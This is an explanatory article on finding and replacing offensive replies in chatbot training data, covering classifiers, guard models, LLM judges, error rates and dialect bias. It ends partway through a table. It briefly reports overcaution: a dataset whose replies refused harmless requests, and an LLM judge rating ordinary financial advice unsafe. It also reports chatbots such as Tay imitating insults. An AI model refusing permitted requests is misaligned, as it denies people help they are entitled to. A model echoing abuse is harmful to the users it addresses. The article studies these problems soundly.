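# Detecting and replacing offensive responses in dialogue training data

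## How a chatbot learns offensive replies from its training data

A chatbot, or dialogue model, takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Developers train it on earlier conversations, such as forum threads, chats between paid workers, and logs of people talking to older chatbots. Some replies in this data are insults, slurs or expressions of prejudice, and a model that learns from them will produce similar ones. Developers can screen a chatbot's output while people use it. They can also change what the model learns by finding the offensive replies before training and deleting them or replacing them with better ones.

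### Contexts, responses and likelihood

A training example pairs a context, which is the conversation up to some point, with a response, which is the reply that came next. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook's researchers had trained on 1.5 billion such examples from Reddit. They cut each context and each response to at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

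During training the model reads the context and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the response in the record becomes more probable. For contexts $c_i$ and responses $r_i$, where $x_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of response $i$, the procedure minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid c_i) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid c_i, x_{i,<t})$$

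The second form expands the first. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. This is usually called maximum-likelihood training.

The loss is calculated the same way whether a reply is kind or cruel, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. Suppose one context occurs ten times, seven times with a friendly answer and three times with an insult. The model minimises its loss by giving the insult a probability of 0.3. If it then draws its replies at random from those probabilities, it will insult about three in ten of the people who open a conversation that way. Real contexts seldom repeat word for word, but the model generalises across similar ones, so an insult from a football thread can turn up in another conversation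 about sport.

The sum covers only the tokens of the response. The context appears to the right of the bar because the model uses it to predict the reply, but the loss does not include errors in predicting the context. Developers still train current chat models this way. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes instruction data in which only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss.

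A chatbot learns to imitate insults that appear in the responses it is trained on, while insults in the context give it practice at answering abuse. It needs that practice. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another human, and other studies suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse. A model trained only on polite conversations has no examples of how to respond to abuse. It may even repeat the user's slur, since the models that Xu and colleagues worked with often copied from their input.

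Whether a remark counts as context or as a response depends on how the training examples are set up, not on its wording. In a forum thread, the same remark can be the response in one example and part of the context in the next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a model to behave like a human user by computing the loss on the users' turns in a set of chat logs, so any abuse in those turns became part of the training target. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, built a similar simulator from logs that had already been filtered to remove toxic conversations, which left it less abuse to imitate.

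### What counts as offensive, biased or unsafe

An offensive response insults, demeans or threatens someone, or endorses speech that does. A biased response treats people differently, or assumes something about them, because of a group they belong to. A racist joke is both, but some biased replies look harmless until they are compared with others. For example, Xu and colleagues review an earlier finding that a dialogue system's answer changed from positive to negative when "he" in the prompt became "she".

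"Unsafe" is the broadest of the three labels. It covers offensive and biased replies as well as other harms, such as ignoring a sign that the user may be suicidal or giving medical advice without medical competence. *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists offensive, politically sensitive, unprofessional and biased sentences as unsafe. Some replies are unsafe only because of what came before them, as when a model answers a slur with "I agree".

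Researchers have never settled on one vocabulary, and they define "toxic", the most common word in the field, in different ways. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation, defines it as profanity, or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group. *Optimus* (2025), on a defence for chatbots during fine-tuning, applies it to any language that harms a user. A cheerful swear word between friends is toxic by the first definition but probably not by the second. The choice matters because developers build it into their detectors. Detoxify, a widely used open toxicity classifier, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) quotes. The documentation also warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. A flag from such a tool therefore means that the text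 resembles what its makers labelled toxic, and does not prove that anyone gave offence.

### How common offensive replies are

Xu and colleagues took 2,000 contexts from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a set of chats between crowdworkers who were told not to use toxic language. They had several models reply to each context and ran a safety classifier on the replies. They also report how often the classifier flagged human replies from the same two sources.

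| Who wrote the replies | Flagged, Reddit | Flagged, ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| A model trained on Reddit only | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| BlenderBot: Reddit, then crowdsourced chat | 10.0% | 1.8% |

If the 16.5% rate for human replies held across all 1.5 billion Reddit examples, the corpus would contain nearly 250 million flagged replies. A list of forbidden words caught fewer, 8.8% of the human replies on Reddit and 0.3% of those in ConvAI2. At least 7.7% of the human Reddit replies were therefore flagged without containing a listed word.

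The lower rows show that the models imitate their training data. The classifier flagged the Reddit model's replies slightly more often than those of the people it had learned from. This behavior carried over to the mild contexts of ConvAI2, where the model's replies were flagged at twice the human rate. Further training on crowdsourced conversations, including ConvAI2, roughly halved the rate on Reddit contexts and cut it by more than three quarters on the crowdsourced ones. The classifier makes mistakes, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it scored every row, and its errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 8.1% and 1.8%.

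A chatbot can also learn abuse directly from the people who talk to it. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot trained on anonymised public data. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would become smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets.

Logs of real users' conversations remain a major source of training data. WildChat is a large public collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT models. Suh and colleagues report that 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the original collection, were removed from its biggest release, WildChat-4.8M, leaving 3.20 million. They say that conversations were removed from the public version of the earlier, smaller WildChat-1M if either Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation service flagged them. For the larger release, they give only the counts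 and don't name the detectors.

That third isn't comparable to the 16.5% from Reddit, because it counts whole conversations, which may run to many turns, and the offending words may all be the user's. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes an audit of ToxicChat, another dataset of real chat logs, and describes entries with no assistant reply whose toxic label may have come from the user's prompt. Rates counted by turn are much lower. *ShareChat* (2025), which gathers conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports a toxicity rate of 2.9% for its user turns and cites 6.05% for WildChat's.

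What counts as toxic also depends on the threshold applied to Detoxify's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. WildChat and *ShareChat* both use a threshold of 0.1. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which draws part of its data from WildChat, discards only conversations that score above 0.7, so a remark that scores 0.4 would count as toxic in WildChat but be kept in the 2026 study.

On all five platforms in *ShareChat*, replies tended to be more toxic in conversations where users were more toxic, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Part of this may come from assistants quoting or discussing what the user wrote, since a detector can react to the quoted words. Still, a developer looking for toxic replies will find many of them after toxic prompts, where the chatbot most needs a good example to learn from.

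### What developers do with chat data now

Some developers of recent open models keep the users' prompts and discard the old replies. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers to WildChat prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the filters that followed, which covered unclear licences, incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition, mentions of other developers, irrelevant topics and a few other problems, but not toxicity. The team instead added about 90,000 prompts from three safety datasets to the smaller model's training mix, slightly more than the 83,000 it took from WildChat. The non-reasoning version also uses WildChat, which supplies 302,406 of some 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in the recipe reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

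The Apertus team also filters the general text that a model reads before it sees any chat data. For the first version of the model, described in *Apertus* (2025), the developers ran toxicity classifiers over this text in nine languages and dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in each. *Apertus 1.5* keeps those filters. Its developers also inspected a published dataset meant to teach safe behaviour and found that some replies refused harmless requests, while a few gave harmful answers to dangerous ones. They had one model write the replies from scratch and a second model check them.

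Regenerating every reply with a well-behaved model removes much of the old problem, because its replies contain far fewer insults than those of strangers on Reddit. But the new model still learns to say whatever is in the response position. Even a dataset built for safety can be faulty, as was the one that the Apertus team repaired after other developers had built it.

### From a flagged reply to a retrained model

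Methods for cleaning a dialogue corpus differ greatly in detail but follow the same order. The developer detects the offensive replies, decides what to do with each, trains the model on the altered corpus, and tests the result.

Four actions are possible at the second step. Xu and colleagues illustrate the differences between them with an example in which someone remarks, with an expletive, that a man is ugly, and the reply in the data is "So are you!"

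- **Delete** the example. The insult goes, and so does the context, from which the model might have learned how to answer a rude remark.
- **Replace the reply with a template**, a fixed sentence or pattern. Xu and colleagues put in an offer to change the subject, with a topic picked at random, which in this case was paddleboarding. They call the result baked-in safety, because the trained model should then need no separate filter when people use it.
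- **Rewrite** the reply so that it still fits the conversation. A person or a model might turn "So are you!" into a mild objection to judging people by their looks.
- **Borrow** an ordinary reply from a similar conversation. Liang and colleagues group examples with similar contexts and prefer replies from the large clusters, on the assumption that unsafe replies are few and sit in the small ones. No human writes or approves the substitute.

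Deleting an offensive reply or replacing it with a template requires only the detector. A rewritten or borrowed reply can carry more content, but someone has to make sure it is safe and makes sense in the conversation.

The third step uses the same likelihood formula as before, with new responses in place of the flagged ones. In the fourth step, the developer has to measure at least safety and engagingness. As Xu and colleagues point out, a model that answers every remark with "I don't know how to respond" never offends anyone, but nobody would want to talk to it. They score their models on both measures, and they test safety with hostile users as well as friendly ones.

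All of this rests on the detector, and three numbers describe how good a detector is. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are offensive. Recall is the share of offensive replies that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a corpus of 1,000 replies contains 100 offensive ones, and a detector flags 120 replies, of which 80 are offensive, its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 900 of the 1,000 replies. A detector with low recall leaves offensive replies in the corpus for the model to imitate, and one with low precision leads the developer to delete or overwrite good replies. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though the developer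 may consider one kind of error worse than the other. Dialogue researchers also use "F1" for an unrelated measure, the word overlap between a model's reply and the human reply in the data.

Precision and recall can also be used to correct the rates given earlier. The true share of offensive replies equals the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. In the example, the classifier flags 12% of replies, while 10% of all replies are offensive. If the classifier that flagged 16.5% of the Reddit replies had the same precision and recall, the true share would be just under 14%. If it missed more offensive replies than it flagged inoffensive ones, the true share would be above 16.5%.

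## Detecting an offensive reply: classifiers, context and error rates

A detector gives each reply a score and turns the score into a decision. To build one, developers usually start with labelled data. People read some thousands of replies and mark each as safe or unsafe, and a model learns to reproduce the marks. (Some methods do without safety labels and look for replies that differ from the usual ones in similar conversations.)

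The developer then chooses the model's input, which may be the reply $r$ alone or the context $c$ and the reply together. From this input the model calculates a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ and flags the reply if

$$s(c, r) \geq \tau$$

A lower threshold catches more offensive replies but also flags more harmless ones. The mix of training examples affects the same trade-off. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, doubling the share of safe examples in the detector's training data made it more permissive. It labelled some borderline texts safe that a model trained on a balanced set labelled unsafe.

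### Word lists and classifiers for single messages

A word list is the simplest detector and needs no training. It scores a reply 1 if the reply contains a listed word and 0 if it doesn't. It misses every insult made of ordinary words, and it flags harmless questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?" That example comes from *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 6,011 user prompts with such misleading phrases marked as harmless.

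Detoxify and Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity, are utterance classifiers, which score one message at a time. They learn from labelled comments and, unlike a word list, can distinguish offensive from harmless uses of the same word, but only if the training data contains enough examples of both. HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, contains pairs of sentences that use the same word, once hatefully and once harmlessly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews its results for two trained classifiers and two commercial moderation services. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. On slurs that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way, they were right in only about 18% to 40% of cases, and the commercial services did worst. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training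 data, where harmless swearing is common but friendly uses of slurs are not.

An utterance classifier has no way to catch an "I agree" that follows a slur, because nothing in those two words is offensive.

### DiaSafety: replies that are harmless on their own

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built DiaSafety, a dataset of such cases with 11,492 pairs of one context and one reply, 5,181 of them unsafe. Most of the pairs come from Reddit. The team took others from public collections of medical and mental-health conversations, and produced more by having two chatbots, DialoGPT and Blenderbot, answer prompts likely to provoke an unsafe reply.

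The researchers first dropped every reply that Detoxify scored above 0.3. Crowdworkers then read the remaining replies without their contexts, and the researchers discarded any that were unsafe on their own. For three of the five categories, three workers then read each reply with its context, and the majority decided the label. For the other two, the researchers used one classifier to detect medical advice and another to detect agreement, and had people check a random sample of 200.

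| Category | Example of an unsafe reply | Unsafe / safe pairs | Quality of labels | F1 with context | F1 on reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending user | "Aren't you?", to a user who has called the bot a troll | 878 / 643 | κ = 0.50 | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Risk ignorance | Agreeing with a user who asks whether suicide is the only way out | 940 / 1,000 | κ = 0.24 | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Unauthorised expertise | Explaining a symptom of pneumonia as a doctor would | 937 / 1,674 | 92% correct | 94.5 | 90.9 |
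| Toxicity agreement | "I agree", to praise of a violent act | 1,445 / 1,765 | 93% correct | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Biased opinion | Guessing that the people there are lazy, when the user mentions Cape Verde | 981 / 1,229 | κ = 0.36 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The symbol κ (kappa) measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

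$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over the three categories that people labelled, κ was 0.37. If safe and unsafe labels were equally common, two workers would agree by chance on half the pairs, and a κ of 0.37 would mean they agreed on about 69%. For risk ignorance, they would have agreed on 62%. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict the majority vote of three workers, who often disagreed.

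The team then tested existing detectors on a tenth of the data. The figures below are for the unsafe class, in per cent.

| Detector | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | none | 46.6 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| Detoxify | reply | 65.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Detoxify | context and reply | 55.3 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| Perspective API | reply | 61.5 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| Perspective API | context and reply | 53.8 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
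| BAD classifier | context and reply | 65.9 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Detoxify, trained further on DiaSafety | context and reply | 75.8 | 82.4 | 79.0 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | context and reply | 83.6 | 85.8 | 84.7 |

Detoxify scored only 9.9 on replies alone, partly because the team had already used it to remove the replies it would have caught. Perspective API, which the team did not use in this way, scored nearly as low. People had also judged these replies harmless when they read them alone, so the low scores mean that both tools' results matched the human judgments.

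Adding the context raises Detoxify's F1 to 56.9, but that is still below the roughly 62 that a detector would score by flagging every reply, since 45% of the pairs are unsafe. Flagging everything would also score slightly higher than the BAD classifier, which was trained on dialogues in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. With the context, Detoxify's recall rose but its precision fell. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher recall to toxic language in the contexts themselves. If so, Detoxify was reacting to the user's words and would flag a good answer to an insult as readily as a bad one.

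Their own classifier does better. It combines five copies of RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, one for each category. Each copy labels a pair safe, unsafe or not applicable, and the classifier flags a reply if any copy labels it unsafe. When the classifier also had to name the category, its overall F1 was 84.0 with the context and 70.6 without. Context therefore improves detection, but 70.6 is high for replies that people had judged harmless on their own. This is partly because replies giving medical advice contain the names of drugs and diseases, which the classifier can use without the context.

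The two categories with the highest F1, at 94.5, are the only two labelled by a classifier. A model can probably reproduce another model's labels more easily than the divided opinions of crowdworkers, so those scores may overstate how well the detector recognises harm. Biased opinion was the weakest category, at 66.0. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many social groups that a remark can target, each with few examples in the data.

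Training Detoxify further on DiaSafety gave a lower F1 than training plain RoBERTa, 79.0 against 84.7. The DiaSafety paper concluded that the two kinds of detection work better apart, with Detoxify checking the reply first and the context classifier checking whatever passes. This two-step check found that only 3.7% of replies from the medium-sized Blenderbot were unsafe on their own, averaged over the five categories of context. But in the toxicity-agreement category, 45.0% of the replies were unsafe agreement, so testing with Detoxify alone would have made the chatbot seem quite safe.

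### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts and replies according to a written safety policy. Examples include Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard takes instructions, a list of harm categories and the dialogue so far as input. It labels the latest message safe, controversial or unsafe, assigns it a category and, if the message is a reply, indicates whether the assistant refused. Its "unethical acts" category includes insults, threats, hate speech and discrimination.

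The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples. These include pairs with similar wording but opposite labels, such as requests for how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model would not learn to flag the verb "make". Developers can adjust the threshold for flagging a reply by counting those labelled "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the dataset. For the largest version of the model, strict mode has the higher F1 on SafeRLHF replies (70.5 against 64.2), while loose mode has the higher F1 on XSTest replies (93.7 against 92.1).

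The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, averaged over seven English test sets of replies, of 83.9 for its largest model, 79.9 for WildGuard, 70.7 for Llama Guard 3 and 67.5 for the larger and newer Llama Guard 4. The Qwen3Guard score is inflated because it uses whichever mode did better on each test. Scores vary more between tests than between models. Llama Guard 3, for example, scores 89.8 on XSTest and 45.2 on SafeRLHF. Makers of test sets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and a guard model does well on a test when its developers drew the line where the test's makers did. Newer detectors use a small added classifier, called a probe, to read a language model's internal activations. The best probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) has an F1 of 87.3 on unsafe replies.

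Guards receive whole conversations, but results conflict on how well they use that context. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested small guards on conversations that turn harmful step by step. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored close to a perfect 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations with human-written prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. However, the harmful and harmless conversations in that second set came from different collections, so a detector could have separated them by subject or style without following how the conversation developed.

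Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, tested the use of context more directly. On a standard test, their detector identified the type of harm in a dialogue with a macro F1 (F1 averaged over categories) of 0.93 to 0.95. They then wrote 60 pairs of dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same sentence, but the earlier turns show the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one and endorsing it in the other. Versions of the detector, along with a simpler baseline, classified both dialogues correctly in at most two pairs, and labelled 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues harmful. Tossing a coin for each dialogue would get both right in 15 pairs on average. The set is small and the researchers labelled it themselves, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap between the two tests to those limitations. A detector can probably pass the standard test largely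 by relying on vocabulary.

Guards also give poor estimates of their own reliability when the format of the input changes. Developers measure this with expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

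Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a guard is 95% confident on average and right 65% of the time, the error is 30 points. Every public guard that Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested in *UniGuard* had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Those inputs were logs of AI agents and rules written for a particular use, not forum threads. Still, a threshold that works on assistant chats may flag far too much or too little in another corpus, so the developer should check a sample by hand before relying on the threshold.

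### LLM judges

Instead of training a detector, a developer can write out rules and have a general-purpose language model apply them as an "LLM judge". Some trained detectors also accept written rules. *ShieldLM* (2024) describes one, with a set of rules for DiaSafety, some of which depend on what the user said. One rule treats a reply as unsafe if the user voices an improper opinion and the reply doesn't reject it. Another treats a reply as safe if it has nothing to do with the user's unsafe remark.

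Judges do better on some kinds of harm than on others. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules, and the judge agreed with the people nearly as well as they agreed with one another (κ of 0.71 against 0.76). *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar result for stereotyped replies, which is encouraging given DiaSafety's trouble with biased opinions. Agreement was lower for harmful replies from a simulated counsellor in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where the judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that experts called harmful, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

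*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on about 350 prompts. The judges were more consistent on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it, while the others mostly rated it safe. DiaSafety also classes such advice as unsafe, at least in medicine, under its category of unauthorised expertise. Two developers who clean the same corpus with different judges could therefore end up with quite different data, even if each judge applies its own standard correctly.

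### What the error rates mean for a whole corpus

Unsafe replies make up nearly half of test sets such as DiaSafety but are much rarer in real corpora, where a flag is therefore more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose 4% of the replies in a corpus of one million are offensive, close to the rate at which Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged human replies in ConvAI2, and that a detector catches 80% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the inoffensive ones.

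| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Inoffensive | 48,000 | 912,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 80,000 flagged replies, 32,000 are offensive, a precision of 40%. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the share of offensive replies falls from 4% to 0.87% (8,000 of the remaining 920,000). This also deletes three inoffensive replies for every two offensive ones.

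In general, for a share $\pi$ of offensive replies, a recall $R$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

On a test set with 45% unsafe replies, as in DiaSafety, the same detector would have a precision of 93%, because there are fewer good replies for it to flag by mistake. Precision or F1 from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to performance on a corpus where offence is rare, and a developer needs to know recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

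Sun and colleagues' classifier recognised 85.9% of safe replies, so it raised a false alarm on 14.1%. If 4% of a million replies were unsafe, a classifier with the same error rates would flag more than 135,000 good replies, and its precision would be about 20%. This estimate is pessimistic because the safe replies in DiaSafety come from conversations chosen to be difficult. The best probes in the *SingProbe Technical Report* have false-alarm rates of 0.01% to 0.02%, which would lose fewer than 200 of the 960,000 good replies. But those rates were measured on harmless answers written by language models. People on forums swear, tease and quote each other, so the false-alarm rate on their replies is likely to be a good deal higher.

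The developer can instead raise the threshold. Suppose this lowers recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The detector then flags 24,000 offensive replies and 9,600 good ones, and precision rises to 71%. The offensive share of the remaining replies is now 1.66%, almost twice what it was before. Which setting is better depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If a person reads it first, false alarms only take up that person's time, and a low threshold makes sense. At ten seconds each, the 80,000 flagged replies in the first example would take about 222 hours to read.

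### Whose replies the false alarms hit

False alarms fall more heavily on some speakers and subjects, so losing the 48,000 good replies in the example would matter more than losing a random sample of the same size from a large corpus. The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study of widely used hate-speech datasets by Sap and colleagues. According to Sabadin and colleagues, classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The annotators were part of the cause, as they were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Another 2019 study found the same bias in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets.

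Words for groups of people cause a related problem. If "gay" appears in the training data mostly inside insults, a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. It will then flag harmless remarks that contain the word, such as a man saying that he is gay and married.

Newer tools still show the dialect bias. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used model from the makers of Detoxify, and found that on average it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. A filter that applies the same threshold to both will therefore delete a larger share of the African American English. The bias also affects reward models, which score candidate replies during the training of current chatbots. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that these models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences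 on African American texts, and were often biased against such texts.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training corpora, where it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. A model trained on the filtered data therefore has few examples of the dialect to learn from. Detection is also weak in other languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five systems, ranging from a word list to current guard models, could tell harmful sentences from harmless lookalikes in eleven languages. The system did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

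### The 2026 audit of filters and guards

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared how often four filters for training data and three guard models flagged sentences that mention different groups. The sentences came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two were trained classifiers. The guard models were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. The rates are so high because at least one filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison.

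| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The slur list, by contrast, flagged fewer sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains few words aimed at transgender people. The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central Americans, of which Llama Guard flagged 95.9% and Qwen3Guard 98.7%.

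These gaps alone don't prove that the systems are unfair. Nearly all the Central American sentences (99.3%) contained a word from the list of sexual terms, and many may have come from pornography or advertisements, which could be why the guards flagged them. Stronger evidence comes from two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guards flagged. These figures don't measure the systems' ordinary error rates, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guards disagreed. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other (κ = 0.46).

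Using a second detector to check the first is a limited safeguard, because two detectors that react to the same words will make many of the same mistakes. Qwen3Guard's verdicts agreed more with the list of sexual terms (κ = 0.50) than with Llama Guard's verdicts (κ = 0.30).

### Keeping or removing flagged text

The students in the audit also wrote down what harm might come from keeping or removing a sentence. Their most common reason for keeping one was that it gave practical information. They said this of 76 sentences, including one about how doctors examine a wart, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. They defended 54 sentences as political viewpoints, 37 because they represented a group of people and 16 as first-person testimony. They would have removed 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, 35 for inviting risky behaviour and 32 for objectifying people by race, but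 only 14 for hate speech and discrimination. The students judged some similar sentences differently. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because they degraded the women in them, and others for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible.

Most reasons for keeping text concern what a model should know about. They are strong for web pages and for the context half of a dialogue example, but weaker for the response, which the model learns to say. A chatbot can learn from a user's turn that people hold an ugly opinion, without being trained to voice it. If a flagged reply really is an insult, there is little reason to keep it as a response, and the 8,000 offensive replies that the classifier misses in the example are a good reason to set the threshold low.

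When a detector wrongly flags a harmless reply in African American English, deleting the reply and its context will often remove a context in the same dialect too, because people who share a dialect often talk to each other. The chatbot then has less data for learning to understand those users as well as to answer them. Replacing only the reply would at least keep the context. A developer who can't afford to have people read every flagged reply can have them read a sample from each dialect and subject, then raise the threshold for flagging or retrain the detector where most flags are mistakes.

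## Finding bad replies with few or no safety labels

Reading a million replies at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours. Developers who don't have that much time can use weak supervision, which means learning from labels that are easy to get, noisy or indirect. Such a label might be an existing classifier's prediction, or a guess based on how the writer usually behaves. Other methods instead estimate how training on each reply would change the chatbot.

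### Imputed labels

Suppose a developer has some labelled replies and many more unlabelled ones. They train a classifier on the labelled part (the teacher), have it label the rest, and train a new classifier (the student) on everything. The teacher's guesses are called imputed labels. If $G$ is the set of replies $x$ with human labels $y$, and $U$ is the set of replies $u$ with imputed labels $\hat{y}(u)$, the student $f$ minimises

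$$\sum_{(x,y) \in G} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{u \in U} \ell(f(u), \hat{y}(u))$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues tried this with a safety classifier of 622 million parameters. Their human-labelled data was about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and about 24,000 messages collected for chatbot safety. The teacher then labelled text from Reddit and from a crowdsourced chat dataset. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class.

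| Test set | Human labels only | With imputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| Messages collected for chatbot safety | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| Chats in which people provoked a bot | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Average | 81.6 | 79.9 |

Most of the loss came from messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, the kind a teacher is most likely to get wrong. The second sum in the formula penalises the student for disagreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong.

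If the detector in the earlier example of a million replies were the teacher, it would give the student three false examples of offence for every two true ones. The student could average out many random mistakes, because nothing in the text would predict them. But classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as flagging friendly uses of slurs, and the student can learn that pattern as easily as a correct one. If the student then becomes the teacher for another round, the mistake carries over again. The student is more likely to improve on the teacher if it has information the teacher lacked, such as the context of each reply.

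The two classifiers also performed about equally well in practice. When they screened BlenderBot's output in 180 hostile test dialogues, human judges accepted 87.2% of the replies with the ordinary classifier and 83.9% with the one trained on imputed labels, a difference of six replies. When the classifiers instead chose which training replies to replace, judges accepted 75.6% with the ordinary classifier and 78.3% with the other, a difference of five replies.

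The size of the labelled unit may affect whether a classifier can learn from weak labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a token-level classifier could bootstrap from weak labels, while a document-level classifier could not. They were looking for medical text, which has a distinctive vocabulary, so the result may not hold for insults made of ordinary words.

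Disagreement among human annotators also limits how accurate these methods can be. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) extends a small number of human preferences to other examples. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between assistant replies, its classifier was only 60% to 62% accurate. Annotators agreed with one another about 63% of the time, so the classifier had little room to do better. Annotators were similarly divided over DiaSafety's labels for risk ignorance, and imputing more labels would not settle those disagreements.

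### Authors, forums and user reports

Forum data often includes the author of each reply. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the Reddit data and removed every author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. To compare this with removing individual examples when the classifier flagged the context or the reply, they trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on each version of the data.

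| Training data | Share of data kept | Flagged replies, Reddit contexts | The same after training on crowdsourced chat |
|---|---|---|---|
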